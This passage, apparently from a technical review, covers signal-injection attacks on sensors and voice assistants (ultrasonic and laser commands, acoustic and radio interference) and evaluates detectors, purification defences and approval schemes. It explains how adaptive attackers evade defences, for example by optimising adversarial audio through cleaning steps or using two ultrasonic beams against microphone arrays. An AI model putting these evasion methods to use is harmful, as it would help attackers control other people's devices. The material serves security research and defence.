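Data sheets rarely contain this information because manufacturers mostly test whether a sensor measures its intended quantity accurately. Electromagnetic compatibility tests expose sensors to radio interference, but only in specified frequency ranges. Xiao and colleagues recommend using known weaknesses to decide which other signals to test, and simulating how sound and electromagnetic fields affect a design before building it.

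Tests of hardware defences may still miss deliberate tampering. In *SenTrojan*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) altered the circuits of 14 sensors. In normal use, the sensors' output remained more than 97% similar to that of unaltered ones, so they could pass ordinary functional tests. A buyer who relies on a hardware defence therefore also has to trust the companies that designed, made and assembled the sensor.

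## Tests of software that detects or cleans suspect signals

Software can look for traces of an attack in the stored samples, or change the samples to destroy whatever an attacker has added. Manufacturers can send either kind to devices that people already own. The best detectors of ultrasonic commands were right about 99% of the time in their inventors' tests. They did worse against some attacks designed to avoid them, and attackers who knew about the simpler cleaning methods easily got past them. If real attacks are rare, most of the alarms from even a 99% accurate detector will be false.

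### Detecting distortion in a recording

In 2017, Zhang and colleagues noticed that a voice recovered from a 25 kHz carrier differed between 500 and 1,000 Hz from the same voice played aloud. They trained a support vector machine, a program that learns a boundary between two groups of examples, to tell the two apart using 15 features of the sound. Their data were 24 recordings of "Hey Siri" in 12 synthetic voices, each recorded once as ordinary sound and once by ultrasound. They trained the program on ten recordings, and it classified the other 14 correctly, seven of each kind.

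This shows that the idea is feasible but gives little information about its accuracy. A detector that missed a third of all attacks would still have a 6% chance of catching seven out of seven. The test also contained only one phrase and no human voices. Several of the same researchers later developed a different detector, and Zhang, Ji and colleagues acknowledge in *EarArray* (2021) that the earlier features vary significantly between types of microphone.

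Roy and colleagues based their 2018 detector, LipRead, on the $v^2$ residue that distortion leaves at very low frequencies. Measuring the energy there was not enough. Fans, air conditioners and wind also produce sound below 50 Hz, and an attacker can transmit more quietly to leave less residue. LipRead therefore combines three measurements:

- *Power* is the amount of energy below 50 Hz.
- *Correlation* is how closely the energy below about 20 Hz rises and falls with the fundamental frequency of the voice. The program ignores moments when the voice is weaker than its average.
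- *Amplitude skew* is the ratio of the largest upward peaks in the waveform to the largest downward ones. Ordinary speech has peaks of similar size in both directions.

Apart from a constant, the microphone records a signal proportional to $2v + v^2$, where $v$ is the attacker's voice signal. The skew arises because $v^2$ is never negative. If $v$ peaks at 0.5 and −0.5, the recorded peaks are proportional to 1.25 and −0.75, so the upward peak is 1.67 times as large as the downward one. If $v$ peaks at 0.1 and −0.1, the ratio is only 1.11. An attacker can therefore reduce the skew by modulating the carrier less strongly, but this also weakens the command.

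Roy and colleagues collected five hours of human commands and seven hours of ultrasonic ones. They report that LipRead had an overall precision (the share of alarms that are real attacks) of 97% and an overall recall (the share of attacks that raise an alarm) of 98%. For attacks without deliberate manipulation, they report 98% precision and 99% recall in one place and 99% for both in another. When they played 130 household noises at up to 80 dB, well above the 65 dB of the voice, LipRead still caught nearly every attack but raised slightly more false alarms.

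The researchers also tried to defeat their own detector with 4,000 altered commands that a voice assistant still obeyed. Most contained random noise, and 500 had more carefully designed distortions, such as extra ultrasonic frequencies that left a residue unrelated to the voice. An attacker who adds enough noise to spoil the correlation also raises the power below 50 Hz, which is itself suspicious. Some attacks still looked too much like the 450 words people had spoken for comparison, so the researchers added the skew measurement. In another test, four kinds of injected noise did not significantly reduce the detector's performance.

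The 4,000 attempts targeted power and correlation, so they are weaker evidence about an attacker who tries to disguise all three measurements together. Roy and colleagues acknowledge that they have not proved such an attack impossible. Zhang, Ji and colleagues cite the 2019 work by He, Bian and colleagues on cancelling inaudible commands, and write that an attacker can conceal all three. They also found that amplitude skew revealed attacks on a Samsung Galaxy S6 Edge+ but not on an iPhone 4S or iPhone SE. Roy and colleagues had tested a Samsung S6 and separate microphone chips, and had expected one decision rule to work on every device.

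Before settling on this design, they rejected several others. One estimated the distance between the attacker's loudspeakers, since the long-range attack needs at least two. It worked consistently for loudspeakers more than 2 cm apart, but would miss a short-range attack from a single loudspeaker.

### Filters that remove the evidence

LipRead needs very low frequencies, which voice systems often discard. In the typical assistant that Zhang and colleagues describe, the first digital step removes everything outside the audible range, including the residue below 20 Hz. Microphone data sheets specify a response only from 20 Hz upwards, although Roy and colleagues' recordings show that some microphones pass enough energy below this. EarArray removes everything below 50 Hz before it analyses a recording, so LipRead could not work on the same filtered samples.

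A gentle filter harms detection less than a steep one. A first-order high-pass filter, which weakens frequencies below its cutoff, leaves about 20% of the amplitude at 10 Hz if the cutoff is 50 Hz. It weakens the residue and the background noise equally, so the correlation between residue and voice hardly changes. But the residue's power falls by 14 dB, and a threshold set for unfiltered recordings would miss it. Removing the low-frequency part of $v^2$ also reduces the skew. For a single tone with a peak of 0.5, the ratio falls from 1.67 to 1.29. A filter that sets the low frequencies to zero leaves only this smaller skew to detect.

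The detector therefore has to run before any such filter. A phone manufacturer can arrange this, but the developer of a voice app may receive only the filtered recording.

### Comparing the loudness at several microphones

EarArray relies on a difference between how audible sound and ultrasound reach the device, which does not depend on how a particular microphone distorts sound. A 500 Hz sound has a wavelength of 69 cm, so it bends around a smart speaker 10 cm wide and reaches all sides at similar strength. At 25 kHz the wavelength is 1.4 cm, so the device casts an acoustic shadow. If the ultrasound is 10 dB weaker at the back than at the front, the square law makes the resulting command 20 dB weaker there.

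Zhang, Ji and colleagues built a cylinder with one microphone on top and four around its side. Their program measures how much the loudness varies between microphones and how similar the recorded spectra are, and a support vector machine uses these measurements to classify the command. It distinguished ultrasonic commands, sent on carriers of 25, 32 and 40 kHz, from audible ones with 99% accuracy. It also identified which quarter of the room an attack came from with at least 97.89% accuracy. A flat, phone-sized prototype with three microphones was more than 96.8% accurate.

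The researchers built their own devices because commercial phones did not let them record each microphone separately. Their main prototype may also have an advantage over commercial smart speakers, because the ones they list have two to seven microphones, all on the top surface, where the shadow would probably be weaker than behind the device. They expect their method to detect laser attacks too, since the beam reaches only one microphone, but they did not test this.

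Roy and colleagues had considered a similar detector in 2018. They compared the loudness at microphones about 7 cm apart, which reliably separated attacks from real speech until they aimed two ultrasonic beams at the device from opposite directions. The beams evened out the loudness, and Alexa still accepted the command. They dropped the detector partly because two attackers might do this from opposite sides of a house, and partly because it needed several microphones.

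When Zhang, Ji and colleagues attacked with two ultrasonic arrays on opposite sides of the cylinder, each 60 cm away, EarArray caught 85.7% of attacks and its overall accuracy fell to 91.1%. At that detection rate, if attempts were independent, an attacker who made five would have a 54% chance that at least one went undetected, though a device could block further attempts by locking itself after the first alarm. An obstacle in front of the attacker or a nearby wall had little effect, and accuracy stayed above 97%.

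### Covered pixels in a camera

A camera picture can contain almost any pattern of brightness, so software has trouble distinguishing an injected signal from the scene. But many image sensors have optically black pixels along the edge, which are identical to the others except that an opaque layer blocks the light. Manufacturers use them to measure the sensor's background noise. These pixels normally record only this noise, so a sudden change in their values suggests interference.

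Zhang, Yang and colleagues used black pixels in 2026 to detect radio attacks on four sensor models. Their program calculates the standard deviation of the black pixels' values in each frame, a measure of how widely they vary, and raises an alarm if it exceeds a threshold. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but misses more attacks. The equal error rate, at which the rates of false alarms and missed attacks are the same, ranged from 0.9% to 4.2% depending on the sensor. The program takes 0.135 milliseconds per frame on a Raspberry Pi. A neural network made almost no errors but took 100 to 200 milliseconds, too slow for a camera that takes 30 frames a second.

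Most sensors do not make their black pixels available to users, so the researchers covered ordinary pixels with opaque material instead. This is a reasonable substitute because the two kinds differ only in the cover. At 20 cm, the stripes disappeared from the pictures and the black pixels no longer showed the attack. At shorter range, the black pixels revealed even attacks too weak to leave clear stripes.

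For the sensor with an equal error rate of 2.7%, the researchers calculated the chance that an attack would escape detection in all 30 frames of one second:

$$0.027^{30} \approx 9 \times 10^{-48}.$$

This assumes that each frame is an independent trial. But if an attack's frequency and antenna position barely affect the black pixels in one frame, they will probably have the same effect in the next. The true chance could be close to 2.7% if the misses come from a few attack settings that always escape detection. The error rate means about 0.8 false alarms a second, or nearly 3,000 an hour. The researchers suggest that the program could require an alarm in most of several successive frames, which would help if the false alarms occurred at random.

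The researchers varied the frequency, power, distance and duration of the attack, but did not search for a signal that corrupts the picture without changing the black pixels. Their shortest burst lasted 6.7 milliseconds, long enough for the default sensor to read about 390 rows at 30 frames a second. An attacker with precise timing might try much shorter bursts between the readings of the black pixels. The researchers argue that this would fail because the sensor exposes one row while it reads another, so the interference would affect both. This is plausible, but testing it would require bursts shorter than the time the sensor takes to read one row.

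### Why an attacker can plan for cleaning

Cleaning programs are mainly a defence against adversarial examples. They rely on the idea that adversarial perturbations are easier to disrupt than ordinary speech. Compression, resampling, filtering or quantisation (rounding each sample to one of a few permitted values) may therefore spoil a perturbation while leaving the words intact.

An adaptive attacker includes the cleaning step in the optimisation. If $g$ is the cleaning program and $f$ the recogniser, the attacker looks for a perturbation $\delta$ that minimises

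$$\ell\left(f(g(x+\delta)),\, y\right) + c\,\lVert\delta\rVert .$$

The computer works out how a slight change to each sample would affect the final transcript, and repeatedly adjusts the samples in the direction that helps the attack. It calculates each effect by multiplying the effects of all the steps between the sample and the transcript, and a filter adds one more step. If the filter removes everything above 4 kHz, changes above 4 kHz have no effect on the transcript, so the optimisation puts the perturbation below 4 kHz.

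An attacker can plan for quantisation, although this seems harder. Suppose the program rounds samples to the nearest 0.1, so that 0.52 becomes 0.5. Changing 0.52 to 0.53 doesn't affect the output, so the attacker can't calculate which way to move the sample. The usual solution is to treat rounding as if it left the sample unchanged, but only when calculating the direction. The optimisation then keeps increasing the sample, and once it reaches 0.56 the program rounds it to 0.6. The cleaning step has now enlarged a change of 0.04 to 0.1. If the defence chooses a cleaning method at random, the attacker can optimise the average result over many methods.

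Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues (2021) explain in *WaveGuard* that attackers had already used these techniques to defeat similar defences for image recognition. The researchers hoped speech would be different because a speech recogniser has more stages and an attack has to produce a whole phrase.

### Comparing transcripts before and after cleaning

WaveGuard does not try to recover the original words. It transcribes the recording twice, once as received and once after cleaning, and raises an alarm if the transcripts differ too much:

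$$d\left(f(x),\, f(g(x))\right) > t.$$

The distance $d$ is the number of characters one must insert, delete or replace to turn one transcript into the other, divided by the length of the longer transcript. "Turn on the light" and "turn on the lights" differ by one character in 18, a distance of 0.06. If cleaning destroys an adversarial perturbation, the two transcripts may have almost nothing in common, which puts the distance close to 1.

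Against attackers who did not know about the defence, most of the cleaning methods worked well at the right strength, and WaveGuard reliably detected examples from four published attacks. An attacker who knows about WaveGuard needs both transcripts to contain the chosen phrase, and can add the two errors together in the optimisation:

$$\ell\left(f(x+\delta),\, y\right) + \ell\left(f(g(x+\delta)),\, y\right) + c\,\lVert\delta\rVert .$$

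Hussain and colleagues tested defences against an attacker with complete knowledge of the system. Simple compression and filtering were much weaker than two methods that rebuild the sound from a compact description of speech. One, linear predictive coding, describes each short stretch of sound by a formula that predicts each sample from the previous ones. The other reduces the recording to mel features and reconstructs a waveform from them. The attacker could not easily bypass these two methods within the researchers' limits on the size of the perturbation.

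An attack that needs a larger perturbation to get past a defence may still succeed if nobody is listening, and a better optimisation might also defeat the defence. An earlier detector transcribed the beginning of a recording separately and compared the result with the beginning of the full transcript. Its inventors had tested it against attackers with partial knowledge, but Hussain and colleagues report that other researchers later fooled it every time by including several possible lengths of the beginning in their optimisation. *aaeCAPTCHA* (2022), a study that uses audio adversarial examples to keep automated programs off websites, notes that another defence, based on compression and filtering, had a high reported detection rate but had not been tested against attackers who adapt to it.

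Comparing transcripts from before and after cleaning is also unsuitable for detecting ordinary injected speech. If ultrasound delivers "open the garage door" clearly, the recogniser should produce the same words both times, just as it would for the owner. A cleaning step can also introduce a new vulnerability, as the attacks on picture resizing show.

### Making attacks audible

In *Dompteur*, Eisenhofer, Schönherr and colleagues (2021) accept that adversarial examples will continue to exist and pursue the more modest goal of forcing attackers to make them audible. Their system removes the parts of a recording that a listener would not hear and keeps only the frequencies that matter for speech, which they put at roughly 300 to 5,000 Hz. They then train a recogniser on what is left.

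To decide what is inaudible, the program uses a model of hearing from the MPEG-1 audio standard. A quiet tone becomes harder to hear next to a loud one of similar frequency, or just after a loud sound. For each moment and frequency, the model gives a hearing threshold $H$. The program sets the component $S$ to zero if

$$S \leq H + \Phi,$$

where all three values are in decibels. At $\Phi = 0$, it removes only what the model considers inaudible. A higher value also removes faint sounds that a person could hear.

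The researchers gave their test attacker full knowledge of the system and did not limit how loud the perturbation could be. The attacks still succeeded, but added an average of 24.33 dB of noise. In a listening test with 355 people, participants could easily tell the attack recordings from unaltered ones, and the attacks were much more noticeable than those on the same recogniser without the defence. With very aggressive filtering, the researchers found no working attacks, but the recogniser also made more mistakes on normal speech.

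Dompteur therefore makes attacks riskier in an occupied room but does little to protect an empty house. It also cannot force attackers to make an ultrasonic command audible, because it judges whether the recorded samples would be audible if played back, and those samples already contain a clear voice. Eisenhofer and colleagues note that an attacker can always replace the whole recording with the spoken command, so no system can block every attack without also restricting genuine users.

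### Purification with diffusion models

A diffusion model is a neural network that learns to remove noise from data in small steps, so it can turn a noisy recording into one that resembles clean speech. AudioPure, presented in *Defending against Adversarial Audio via Diffusion Model* (2023), uses such a model to clean adversarial examples. It first adds a little random noise to drown out the perturbation, then uses the diffusion model to remove both together. It can work in front of an existing recogniser without retraining it, and does not need examples of the attack.

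*Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification* (2026) gives the formula for the first step:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\; x + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\epsilon .$$

Here $x$ is the recording, $\epsilon$ is random noise of standard size 1, and $\bar\alpha_t$ sets the balance between them. With $\bar\alpha_t = 0.99$, the program keeps 99.5% of the recording's amplitude and adds noise of size 0.1. This would drown out a perturbation of size 0.01 but leave loud speech recognisable. Faint consonants may also disappear, and the diffusion model then has to estimate what they were. Adding less noise preserves more of the speech but also more of the perturbation.

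The right amount of noise therefore depends on the recording, but most purifiers add the same amount to every recording. *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) proposes varying the amount according to the response of the program being protected. That program detects synthetic voices, and attackers can add perturbations to make a fake voice pass as real. The paper also notes that AudioPure handled only single-word commands and that a later system, WavePurifier, extended the method to longer speech.

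An attacker who knows how the purifier works can still optimise a signal against it, because the diffusion model is itself a neural network. This takes much more computing than optimising against a filter, since the attacker has to average over many samples of random noise and calculate the effect of every denoising step. A convincing test has to give the attacker enough computing power to do this. If the cleaning strength depends on a detector, the attacker could also look for a malicious signal that the detector classifies as harmless and the purifier barely cleans.

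Purification would probably be useless or harmful against an injected voice command. The diffusion model is meant to reproduce clean speech, and a command recovered from ultrasound is speech with added distortion. If the model removed that distortion, the recogniser would receive a clearer command, and any detector placed after the model would have less evidence of the attack.

### What 99% accuracy means when attacks are rare

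Suppose one command in 100,000 is an attack, and a detector has a recall of 98% and a false-alarm rate of 1%. The attack rate is only an assumption for the sake of the example. In ten million commands, there are 100 attacks, of which the detector catches 98. It also raises about 100,000 false alarms among the genuine commands. The share of alarms that are real is

$$\frac{98}{98 + 99{,}999} \approx 0.00098,$$

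or about one in 1,000. For a household that gives 20 commands a day, this means 73 false alarms a year and, on average, one attack every 14 years.

Precision depends on how many attacks a test contains, so this result is consistent with the 97 to 99% precision that Roy and colleagues report. They recorded attack speech and genuine speech in a ratio of seven to five. If their precision figures reflect that ratio, their false-alarm rate was between about 1.4% and 4.2%, higher than the 1% in this example.

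For half of all alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 100,000. To be 95% sure that a detector's rate was below that, researchers would have to test it on about 300,000 genuine commands without a single false alarm. The LipRead tests used five hours of human speech, which is far too little.

Requiring two detectors to agree can reduce false alarms. If each has the error rates above and their errors are independent, the false-alarm rate falls to 0.01% and recall to 96%, so about 9% of alarms are real. But a noisy fan or a poor microphone could cause errors in both detectors at once, which would make the improvement smaller.

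The number of false alarms matters less if an alarm has mild consequences. Refusing a command or calling the police would be unreasonable when 999 in 1,000 alarms are false, but asking the user 73 times a year to confirm an unusual command might be acceptable.

### Limiting what a voice can do

A device can also limit the damage from attacks that its software fails to detect. Zhang and colleagues list what an attacker could do with inaudible commands, including opening a malicious website, starting a video call to spy on a room, sending false messages and switching a phone to airplane mode. A designer could let any voice set a timer or play music, but require further approval before the device makes a call, sends a message or unlocks a door.

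Approval has to come by a route the attacker does not control. If the assistant asks "Are you sure?" and accepts a spoken answer, the attacker can send an inaudible "yes". A button on the device or a prompt on the owner's phone avoids this problem. Zhang and colleagues also suggest that an attacker could first turn down the volume and dim the screen so that the owner would not notice the question. The device should therefore cancel the command if nobody responds.

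The following table continues the example of a household with 20 commands a day, assuming that one command in 20 is sensitive and nobody approves an attacker's command by mistake.

| When the device asks for approval | Requests a year | Sensitive attacks carried out without approval |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 100% |
| Sensitive commands that raise an alarm | about 4 | 2% |
| All sensitive commands | 365 | 0% |
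| All commands | 7,300 | 0% |

Using the detector to decide when to ask for approval is far more convenient, but the system's protection then depends on the detector. If an attacker used two beams and the detector caught only 85.7% of attacks, as EarArray did in that test, the share of attacks that went through without approval would rise from 2% to 14%. Asking for approval of every sensitive command gives the same protection however well the attacker hides the signal. However, people who receive requests every day may start to approve them without reading them, and the table doesn't account for this.

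For some users the extra approval step is a serious burden. Hussain and colleagues point out that speech interfaces help people with visual or physical impairments and let others keep their hands free. Someone who cannot reach a button loses much of the benefit if the door opens only after they press one, and a driver should not have to look at a phone. The system could offer these users another form of approval, such as a wearable device that confirms they are nearby, but this would not prove that they gave the command.

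Checking the owner's voice on every command would be more convenient, and would close the gap left by checking only the wake word. It would also reject guests and sometimes the owner, such as when they have a cold. A cloned voice or an adversarial example could still pass. In *Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification*, an unprotected voice-checking system had an equal error rate of 1.25% on ordinary recordings. Under attack, the rate rose to 69.35%, worse than the 50% expected from random guessing. A voice check with this weakness might be enough for choosing a user's playlist, but a door lock needs approval that does not pass through the microphone.

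## Field records, official alerts and reviews of the literature

The false-alarm calculation for voice assistants used an assumed rate of one attack in 100,000 commands, but nobody knows the true rate. Almost all the evidence on signal injection comes from researchers attacking their own equipment. Giechaskiel and Rasmussen wrote in a late 2019 survey that such attacks had "so far only been (openly) conducted in a lab environment". Xiao and colleagues drew on researchers' publications for the attacks they scored in their survey, which appeared at the Network and Distributed System Security Symposium (NDSS) in February 2026. Neither survey reports a confirmed criminal use of an inaudible voice command.

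### Accidents and in-band attacks

Xiao and colleagues mention factory explosions, aeroplane crashes and deaths caused by industrial robots, all of which investigators or journalists have linked to wrong sensor readings. These accidents show how much harm a false reading can do, but they involved no attacker, so they are not evidence of signal injection. *SoK: The Next Frontier in AV Security* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026), a review of attacks on autonomous vehicles, cites 617 crashes reported to the US road safety regulator between July 2021 and May 2024. That figure covers crashes from any cause, so it cannot show whether an attack contributed to any of them.

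False satellite-navigation signals are a separate problem. A GPS receiver is designed to pick up radio signals from satellites, and an attacker can overpower them with stronger signals in the same band. Giechaskiel and Rasmussen exclude this attack from their survey because it exploits no hardware flaw, and they exclude false lidar echoes and forged radio messages to tyre-pressure monitors or insulin pumps for the same reason. A confirmed case of GPS spoofing would show that someone was willing to deceive a navigation system, but not that anyone had injected a voice into a microphone.

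### What the lack of confirmed cases can show

Victims may not recognise an attack. People in the room cannot hear an ultrasonic command, and the microphone's filter removes most of the ultrasound before the device stores anything. Any recording contains a voice giving a command, which the owner might attribute to a guest or the television. Attacks on robots and cars can also be hard to recognise. In *From bits to atoms*, a survey of safety in robots and other embodied AI, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note that an attacker's laser pulse and an unlucky reflection can cause the same perception failure.

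Suppose victims recognise and report a share $d$ of all attacks, each independently of the others. The chance that $N$ attacks produce no report at all is

$$(1-d)^N.$$

If victims report 1% of attacks, 100 attacks have a 37% chance of going entirely unreported, and it takes about 300 to bring that chance below 5%. If victims report half, it takes only five. The lack of known cases is therefore reasonable evidence against frequent attacks with conspicuous results, such as a wave of burglaries through voice-controlled locks, but weak evidence against a few discreet ones. It also doesn't show that the attacks are technically difficult, because a criminal may find it easier to steal a password remotely.

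### The 2017 alert on accelerometers

Trippel and colleagues reported their acoustic attacks to ICS-CERT, the US government's emergency response team for industrial control systems, which published an alert on 14 March 2017. The updated version, CISA's *MEMS Accelerometer Hardware Design Flaws (Update A)* (2017), lists 20 sensor models from five manufacturers and says only that they "may be affected". Trippel's experiment covered the same number of models and manufacturers, so the list probably includes the three Murata models that had shown no resonance. Bosch, STMicroelectronics, InvenSense and Analog Devices had confirmed the flaws, but the alert does not mention a confirmation from Murata.

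In the worst case that ICS-CERT describes, an attacker controls the sensor's output predictably and gains some control over a device that relies mainly on unvalidated readings. ICS-CERT says that the danger depends on how the device uses the data, and that an attacker would probably have to be close. It asks organisations to report suspected malicious activity but mentions no known attack. When it issued the alert, ICS-CERT was still working with manufacturers to identify the products that contained the sensors, so the owner of a car or phone could not easily tell whether the alert applied to them.

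The manufacturers put much of the responsibility on the companies that build sensors into products. InvenSense said that its newer sensors were less sensitive to vibration, and advised designers to choose such sensors and to design devices to deal with deliberate interference. Bosch published a security advisory and referred customers to its mounting and soldering instructions.

Analog Devices gave a fuller technical reply. It argued that sound mainly shakes the circuit board, which then shakes the sensor. A board bends in proportion to the fourth power of the distance between its mounting points, so halving that distance should reduce the bending to a sixteenth. If the board moves by an amplitude $d$ at frequency $f$, the acceleration has amplitude

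$$a = Q\,d\,(2\pi f)^2,$$

where $Q$ is the extra amplification at the board's own resonance and equals 1 elsewhere. Because of the squared frequency, tiny movements matter. At 5 kHz and with $Q = 1$, a movement of about 10 nanometres is enough to produce 1 g.

Analog Devices suggested that poor mounting could explain the results on the test boards and the handheld devices. Trippel's measurements partly support this, since the same sensor model gave much larger false readings in one Samsung phone than in another. But the phone with the larger error was a finished product, and its owner could not move the mounting points. The resonant frequency also differed by less than 10% between the bare sensor and the phones, which suggests that the moving mass inside the sensor largely determined it. Analog Devices itself says that a sensor amplifies vibration at its resonant frequency.

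Analog Devices recommended stiffer boards, damping material, better filtering, and trenches in the board to isolate a loudspeaker from the sensor. The trenches would address one of Trippel's attacks, in which a phone's own loudspeaker disturbed its accelerometer. The company also said that an excessive acceleration would produce an out-of-range reading and trigger protection elsewhere in the system. That protection would not detect the offset left by uneven clipping, which can lie well within the normal range.

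### Replies to the attacks on voice assistants

Public replies from manufacturers to DolphinAttack, the 2017 study of ultrasonic commands, are hard to find. Press reports stressed the attack's limits. Fortune (2017) called it "slightly reassuring" that an attacker had to get close to the device. Wyciślik-Wilson wrote on the technology site BetaNews that an attacker would also need a very quiet room. The study's results contradict this, because an Apple Watch usually accepted "Hey Siri" even amid street noise.

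Wyciślik-Wilson also doubted that manufacturers would block high frequencies, since Google's Chromecast and Amazon's Dash buttons used ultrasound to pair with other devices. This was a journalist's guess about their motives. Ning and colleagues later found that nine newer devices were still vulnerable, which is consistent with the guess, but cost or a low estimate of the risk would explain the finding equally well. Blocking ultrasound in software would not have stopped the attack anyway, because the microphone converts the hidden commands to audible frequencies before software receives the signal.

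After Sugawara and colleagues published their laser attack in 2019, Google said it was closely reviewing the research. Amazon told Fox News it was reviewing the work and talking to the researchers, according to FOX 29's *Amazon Alexa, Apple’s Siri and Google Assistant can be hacked using lasers*. Apple, Tesla and Ford had not yet replied. Apple declined to comment for a CNN report carried by KSL NewsRadio, *Researchers used a laser to hack Alexa and other voice assistants* (2019). None of the companies promised a product change in these statements. The researchers told CNN that a real fix required redesigning the microphones, for example by putting an obstacle in the straight path to the membrane.

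The researchers later extended the work. Dark Reading's *Alexa, Disarm the Victim's Home Security System* reported that they were still investigating why microphones respond to light. Schneier's *Manipulating Systems Using Remote Lasers* quotes a report that the newer Amazon Echo 3 was also vulnerable, as were sensors used in medical devices, vehicles and industrial systems.

### What standard tests and data sheets leave out

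According to Xiao and colleagues, manufacturers mainly test properties such as sensitivity and linearity, which describe a microphone's response to speech but not to ultrasound. Electromagnetic compatibility tests cover only electromagnetic interference, so a device could pass them and still respond to ultrasound or a laser.

Research on deliberate electromagnetic interference does not fill this gap because, as Giechaskiel and Rasmussen explain, such interference often involves powerful transmissions meant to damage equipment. An attacker who wants a sensor to report a false but believable temperature uses a much weaker signal and has to avoid causing an obvious failure. A test that only checks whether a device keeps working could therefore miss a successful attack.

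Testing every frequency would be impractical. Xiao and colleagues instead argue that a tester should first ask whether a sensor can convert a given signal into a reading efficiently enough to matter. They consider conventional compatibility tests at micrometre wavelengths impractical and unnecessary for MEMS sensors, because such waves border on light.

Testing a component on its own also cannot reveal problems that arise after assembly. System developers told Xiao and colleagues that some vibration sensors gave inaccurate readings when mounted at certain places on a computer's main board, because of resonances in the complete system. This is a rare report of the problem from ordinary engineering, with no attacker involved.

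In its reply, Analog Devices says that its data sheets list each accelerometer's resonant frequencies, which partly answers Xiao and colleagues' complaint that data sheets omit out-of-band weaknesses. An engineer can use these frequencies to tell which vibrations to avoid, but not to predict what false reading a sound of a given loudness will cause. They also save an attacker some of the work of finding the right tone.

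### How practical the attacks look

Xiao and colleagues score published attacks for range, cost and size, with higher scores for more practical attacks.

| Score | Longest range shown | Cost of equipment | Size of equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | up to 10 cm | over $10,000 | fixed installation |
| 2 | 10 cm to 1 m | $5,000 to $10,000 | not used |
| 3 | 1 to 5 m | $1,000 to $5,000 | fits in a backpack |
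| 4 | 5 to 10 m | $100 to $1,000 | not used |
| 5 | over 10 m | under $100 | hand-held |

They also record whether an attacker needs details of the sensor, such as its resonant frequency. The review lists the topics it excludes but does not describe a systematic search for studies, so a study may be missing for no particular reason. The scores do not reflect how often an attack works, so an attack that succeeded once at 11 metres would score 5 for range, the same as one that always succeeds at that distance.

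| Attack | Longest range | Main practical difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Ultrasound at a microphone | about 20 m | long range needs larger equipment |
| Sound at a motion sensor | 7.7 m | finding the resonance; carrying an amplifier |
| Bright laser at an optical sensor | over 10 m | keeping the beam on target |
| Modulated laser at a microphone | 25 m | keeping the beam on target, often with a tripod |
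| Radio waves | mostly 10 cm or less | costly, bulky equipment and precise positioning |
| Interference through a cable | over 10 m | reaching a connected cable; finding the right frequency |

Blinding an optical sensor looks like the easiest attack, because it needs no details of the sensor and some researchers did it with hand-held lasers costing less than $100. But blinding only makes the sensor's readings useless. Sending a voice signal by laser takes equipment costing between $1,000 and $5,000. Radio attacks work on many kinds of sensor because any wire can act as an antenna, but they usually require close contact and laboratory equipment. Xiao and colleagues think attackers could replace some of this equipment with phone-sized radios and use smartphones for attacks that need only a single tone.

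The review gives 25 metres as the longest range for laser commands, although Sugawara and colleagues reported success at 110 metres. This does not affect the result, because both distances score 5. The review also rates ultrasonic commands as needing no details of the sensor, which is more doubtful. Nearly all microphones produce distortion, but the Nexus 5X in Zhang and colleagues' trials accepted commands on only one carrier frequency. An attacker who did not know the phone's model might have to try many frequencies.

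High scores for range and size can also come from different experiments. Roy and colleagues used 61 loudspeakers to reach phones more than 8 metres away, while Zhang and colleagues' portable transmitter reached 27 cm. Combining the longer range with the smaller transmitter would describe an attack that neither group carried out.

### Feedback control

A false reading does not always make a machine behave dangerously. Many machines use feedback control, repeatedly measuring their own state and correcting any difference from the intended one. Xiao and colleagues write that flight controllers resist most regular disturbances above about 5 Hz. A controller can also predict roughly what its sensors should read after each movement and raise an alarm if the actual readings are very different.

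Suppose a drone estimates its heading by adding up the rotation speeds that its gyroscope reports. A false rotation that swings between 10 degrees a second in each direction, five times a second, moves the estimate by an amplitude of only

$$\frac{10}{2\pi \times 5} \approx 0.3 \text{ degrees}.$$

A constant false reading of 10 degrees a second produces an error of 100 degrees after ten seconds. The controller then turns the drone to correct a rotation that never happened. An attacker therefore gains more from a slow or constant error than from a rapid vibration, and aliasing can make a rapid vibration appear as a slow one in the sampled signal.

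The reviews describe the same drone experiment differently. In 2015, Son and colleagues used sound at the resonant frequency of a drone's gyroscope. Barua and Al Faruque report that the sound made the drone uncontrollable, while Xiao and colleagues cite the study when discussing acoustic disturbances that flight controllers mostly resist. Both descriptions could be right if the outcome depended on the frequency that remained after sampling.

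Xiao and colleagues say that errors from such sensors can grow exponentially, but a constant sensor error alone causes slower growth. A constant gyroscope error makes the heading error grow at a steady rate. If a machine calculates its position from an accelerometer, a constant error $b$ causes a position error of $\tfrac12 bt^2$ after time $t$. An error of 0.1 metres per second squared, about a hundredth of gravity, puts the position wrong by 5 metres after ten seconds and 180 metres after a minute. An unstable controller could make this worse.

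### Combining sensors

Comparing several sensors makes an attack harder, but not if the software relies mainly on the one under attack. This can happen because a common way to combine readings is to give each sensor a weight according to its certainty. If sensor $i$ has a typical error of $\sigma_i$, its weight is

$$w_i = \frac{1/\sigma_i^2}{\sum_j 1/\sigma_j^2}.$$

If three sensors are equally accurate, each has a weight of one third, so a false reading that is off by 10 metres shifts the combined estimate by 3.3 metres. If one sensor has a typical error of 1 metre and the other two have typical errors of 3 metres, the more accurate sensor has a weight of 82%. A false reading from that sensor that is off by 10 metres shifts the estimate by 8.2 metres.

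Shen and colleagues found a weakness in autonomous vehicle software that combined GPS, lidar and motion sensors to estimate the vehicle's position. When lidar and motion readings were both uncertain, the software relied mainly on GPS, so an attacker could control the estimate by sending false GPS signals. These signals were in-band, so the study is evidence about combining sensors, not about hardware flaws. An out-of-band attack on the dominant sensor could have the same effect if it produced equally convincing readings.

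Khan and colleagues examined this problem across a wider set of attacks, including stickers on road signs and objects placed beside the road, which Xiao's group excludes. They searched academic databases, found 124 candidate papers and kept 48 from 2019 to 2025. Of these, 41 studied attacks on the input to a sensor, only seven studied attacks on systems that combine sensors, and 15 included real-world tests. Many papers recommended adding sensors as a defence without testing whether this would stop the attack they had demonstrated. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) also lists the fragility of combined sensors among the field's overlooked problems.

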